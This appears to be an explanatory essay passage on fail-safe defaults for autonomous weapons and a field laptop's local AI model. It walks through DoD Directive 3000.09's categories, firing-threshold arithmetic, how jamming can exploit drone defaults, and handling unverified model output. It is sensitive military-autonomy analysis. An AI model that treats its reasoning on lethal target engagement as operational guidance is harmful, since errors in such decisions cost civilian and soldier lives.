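Answers awaiting review should stay out of the document library. Otherwise the search may later retrieve a false summary, and the local model will repeat it with a citation. Killcommons's system resolves conflicting records "deterministically", meaning that the same conflict always gets the same result. This is predictable, but the result can still be wrong. If the rule keeps the latest entry, for example, a local model's mistaken blood type could replace the correct one from the hospital, so a person should settle conflicts that could hurt someone.

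### What Directive 3000.09 requires

A weapon that loses its link has to do something before anyone can review its decision. Until 2023, American policy explicitly required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications failed, they would attack only targets that an authorised person had already chosen.

The current text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no separate rule for lost communications. A weapon's category determines what it may do. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select and attack targets without further input. The table applies the directive to four cases.

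| After losing its link, the weapon | Treatment under the directive |
|---|---|
| Keeps homing on a tank that the operator chose | Semi-autonomous, so it needs no special senior approval |
| Attacks any tank of a certain model within an area | Autonomous, so senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding |
| Keeps shooting at drones that are attacking a crewed base | Exempt from senior approval if it is designed to let operators intervene and stop it |
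| Can't finish the attack within the intended time and area | It must end the attack or get more input from an operator |

In the last case, a weapon with no link can't get more input, so it has to end the attack. A simple monitor can enforce limits on time and area, but not the choice of target. In the third case, the exemption seems hard to justify for a base defended from a distance if jamming also prevents the operator from stopping the weapon.

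A drone that is semi-autonomous while connected but chooses its own targets when it loses the link has an autonomous mode, so it also needs senior approval. Dropping the old rule may therefore have made little practical difference. But the deputy defence secretary can waive the review for urgent military need, and Human Rights Watch (2023) has called for limits on these waivers.

American policy does not require a "human in the loop", as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials often say it does. The policy directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander could exercise before launch by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target.

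The directive may soon change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The 2023 text, which appears to be the latest public version, doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons, such as the company's laptop. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets should count as part of the weapon. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive might also cover a local model that nominates targets.

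### When stopping costs lives

Stopping is usually the natural default for an attack drone that is looking for new targets when nobody can supervise it. The target may escape, but the unit can often try again. If a gun that protects a base from incoming drones stops, the drones could kill the people inside. The directive counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, but it allows for cases like this by adding that minimising failure "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

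How confident a weapon should be before it fires depends partly on the harm done by holding fire. Suppose a correct shot scores 1 and a wrong one scores −20. If holding fire scores 0, the weapon should fire only when it is at least 95% likely to be right. If holding fire scores −10, the threshold falls to 48%. These numbers are invented, and a commander might reasonably refuse to weigh civilian deaths against soldiers' lives in this way. The calculation also assumes that the detector's confidence is accurate, which is especially doubtful when an enemy is jamming the link and may also be using decoys.

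American policy increasingly emphasises the risk of acting too slowly. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine approved in April 2026, which says the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. In September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. His memo is about equipment approvals, not what a weapon should do without a link, but the same reasoning would favour letting a defensive gun keep firing.

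An enemy can exploit either default for attack drones that lose contact. If the drones always stop, a jammer protects every target within its range. If they start choosing their own targets, the enemy can make them do so near a crowded road or friendly troops by jamming them there. The second default seems worse because it gives the enemy some influence over where the drones attack.

If a drone is designed to stop its mission when its model or link fails, the risks depend on how it stops. A drone that hovers will run out of power, one that lands may let the enemy capture its detector, and one that flies home may reveal where its crew is. An attack drone that breaks off two seconds before impact could hit something its operator never chose.

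The best default response to a failure depends on the task, and the commander should set it before launch. A drone already homing on a confirmed target could finish its attack if only a few seconds remain, since civilians are unlikely to arrive in that time. If it has ten minutes left to fly, it should turn back or crash in an empty area chosen beforehand. A base's gun could keep firing at incoming drones for a fixed period, inside a zone closed to friendly aircraft, with someone beside it who can switch it off by hand.

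The company's laptop rarely has to respond within seconds, so it can usually withhold a doubtful answer safely as long as someone can turn to a manual or a card. An exception would be a captured note that seems to warn of an attack within the hour, written in a language nobody at the post reads. The laptop should then show the doubtful translation, marked as unverified, so the commander can take precautions that would do little harm if the translation were wrong, such as waking the sentries.
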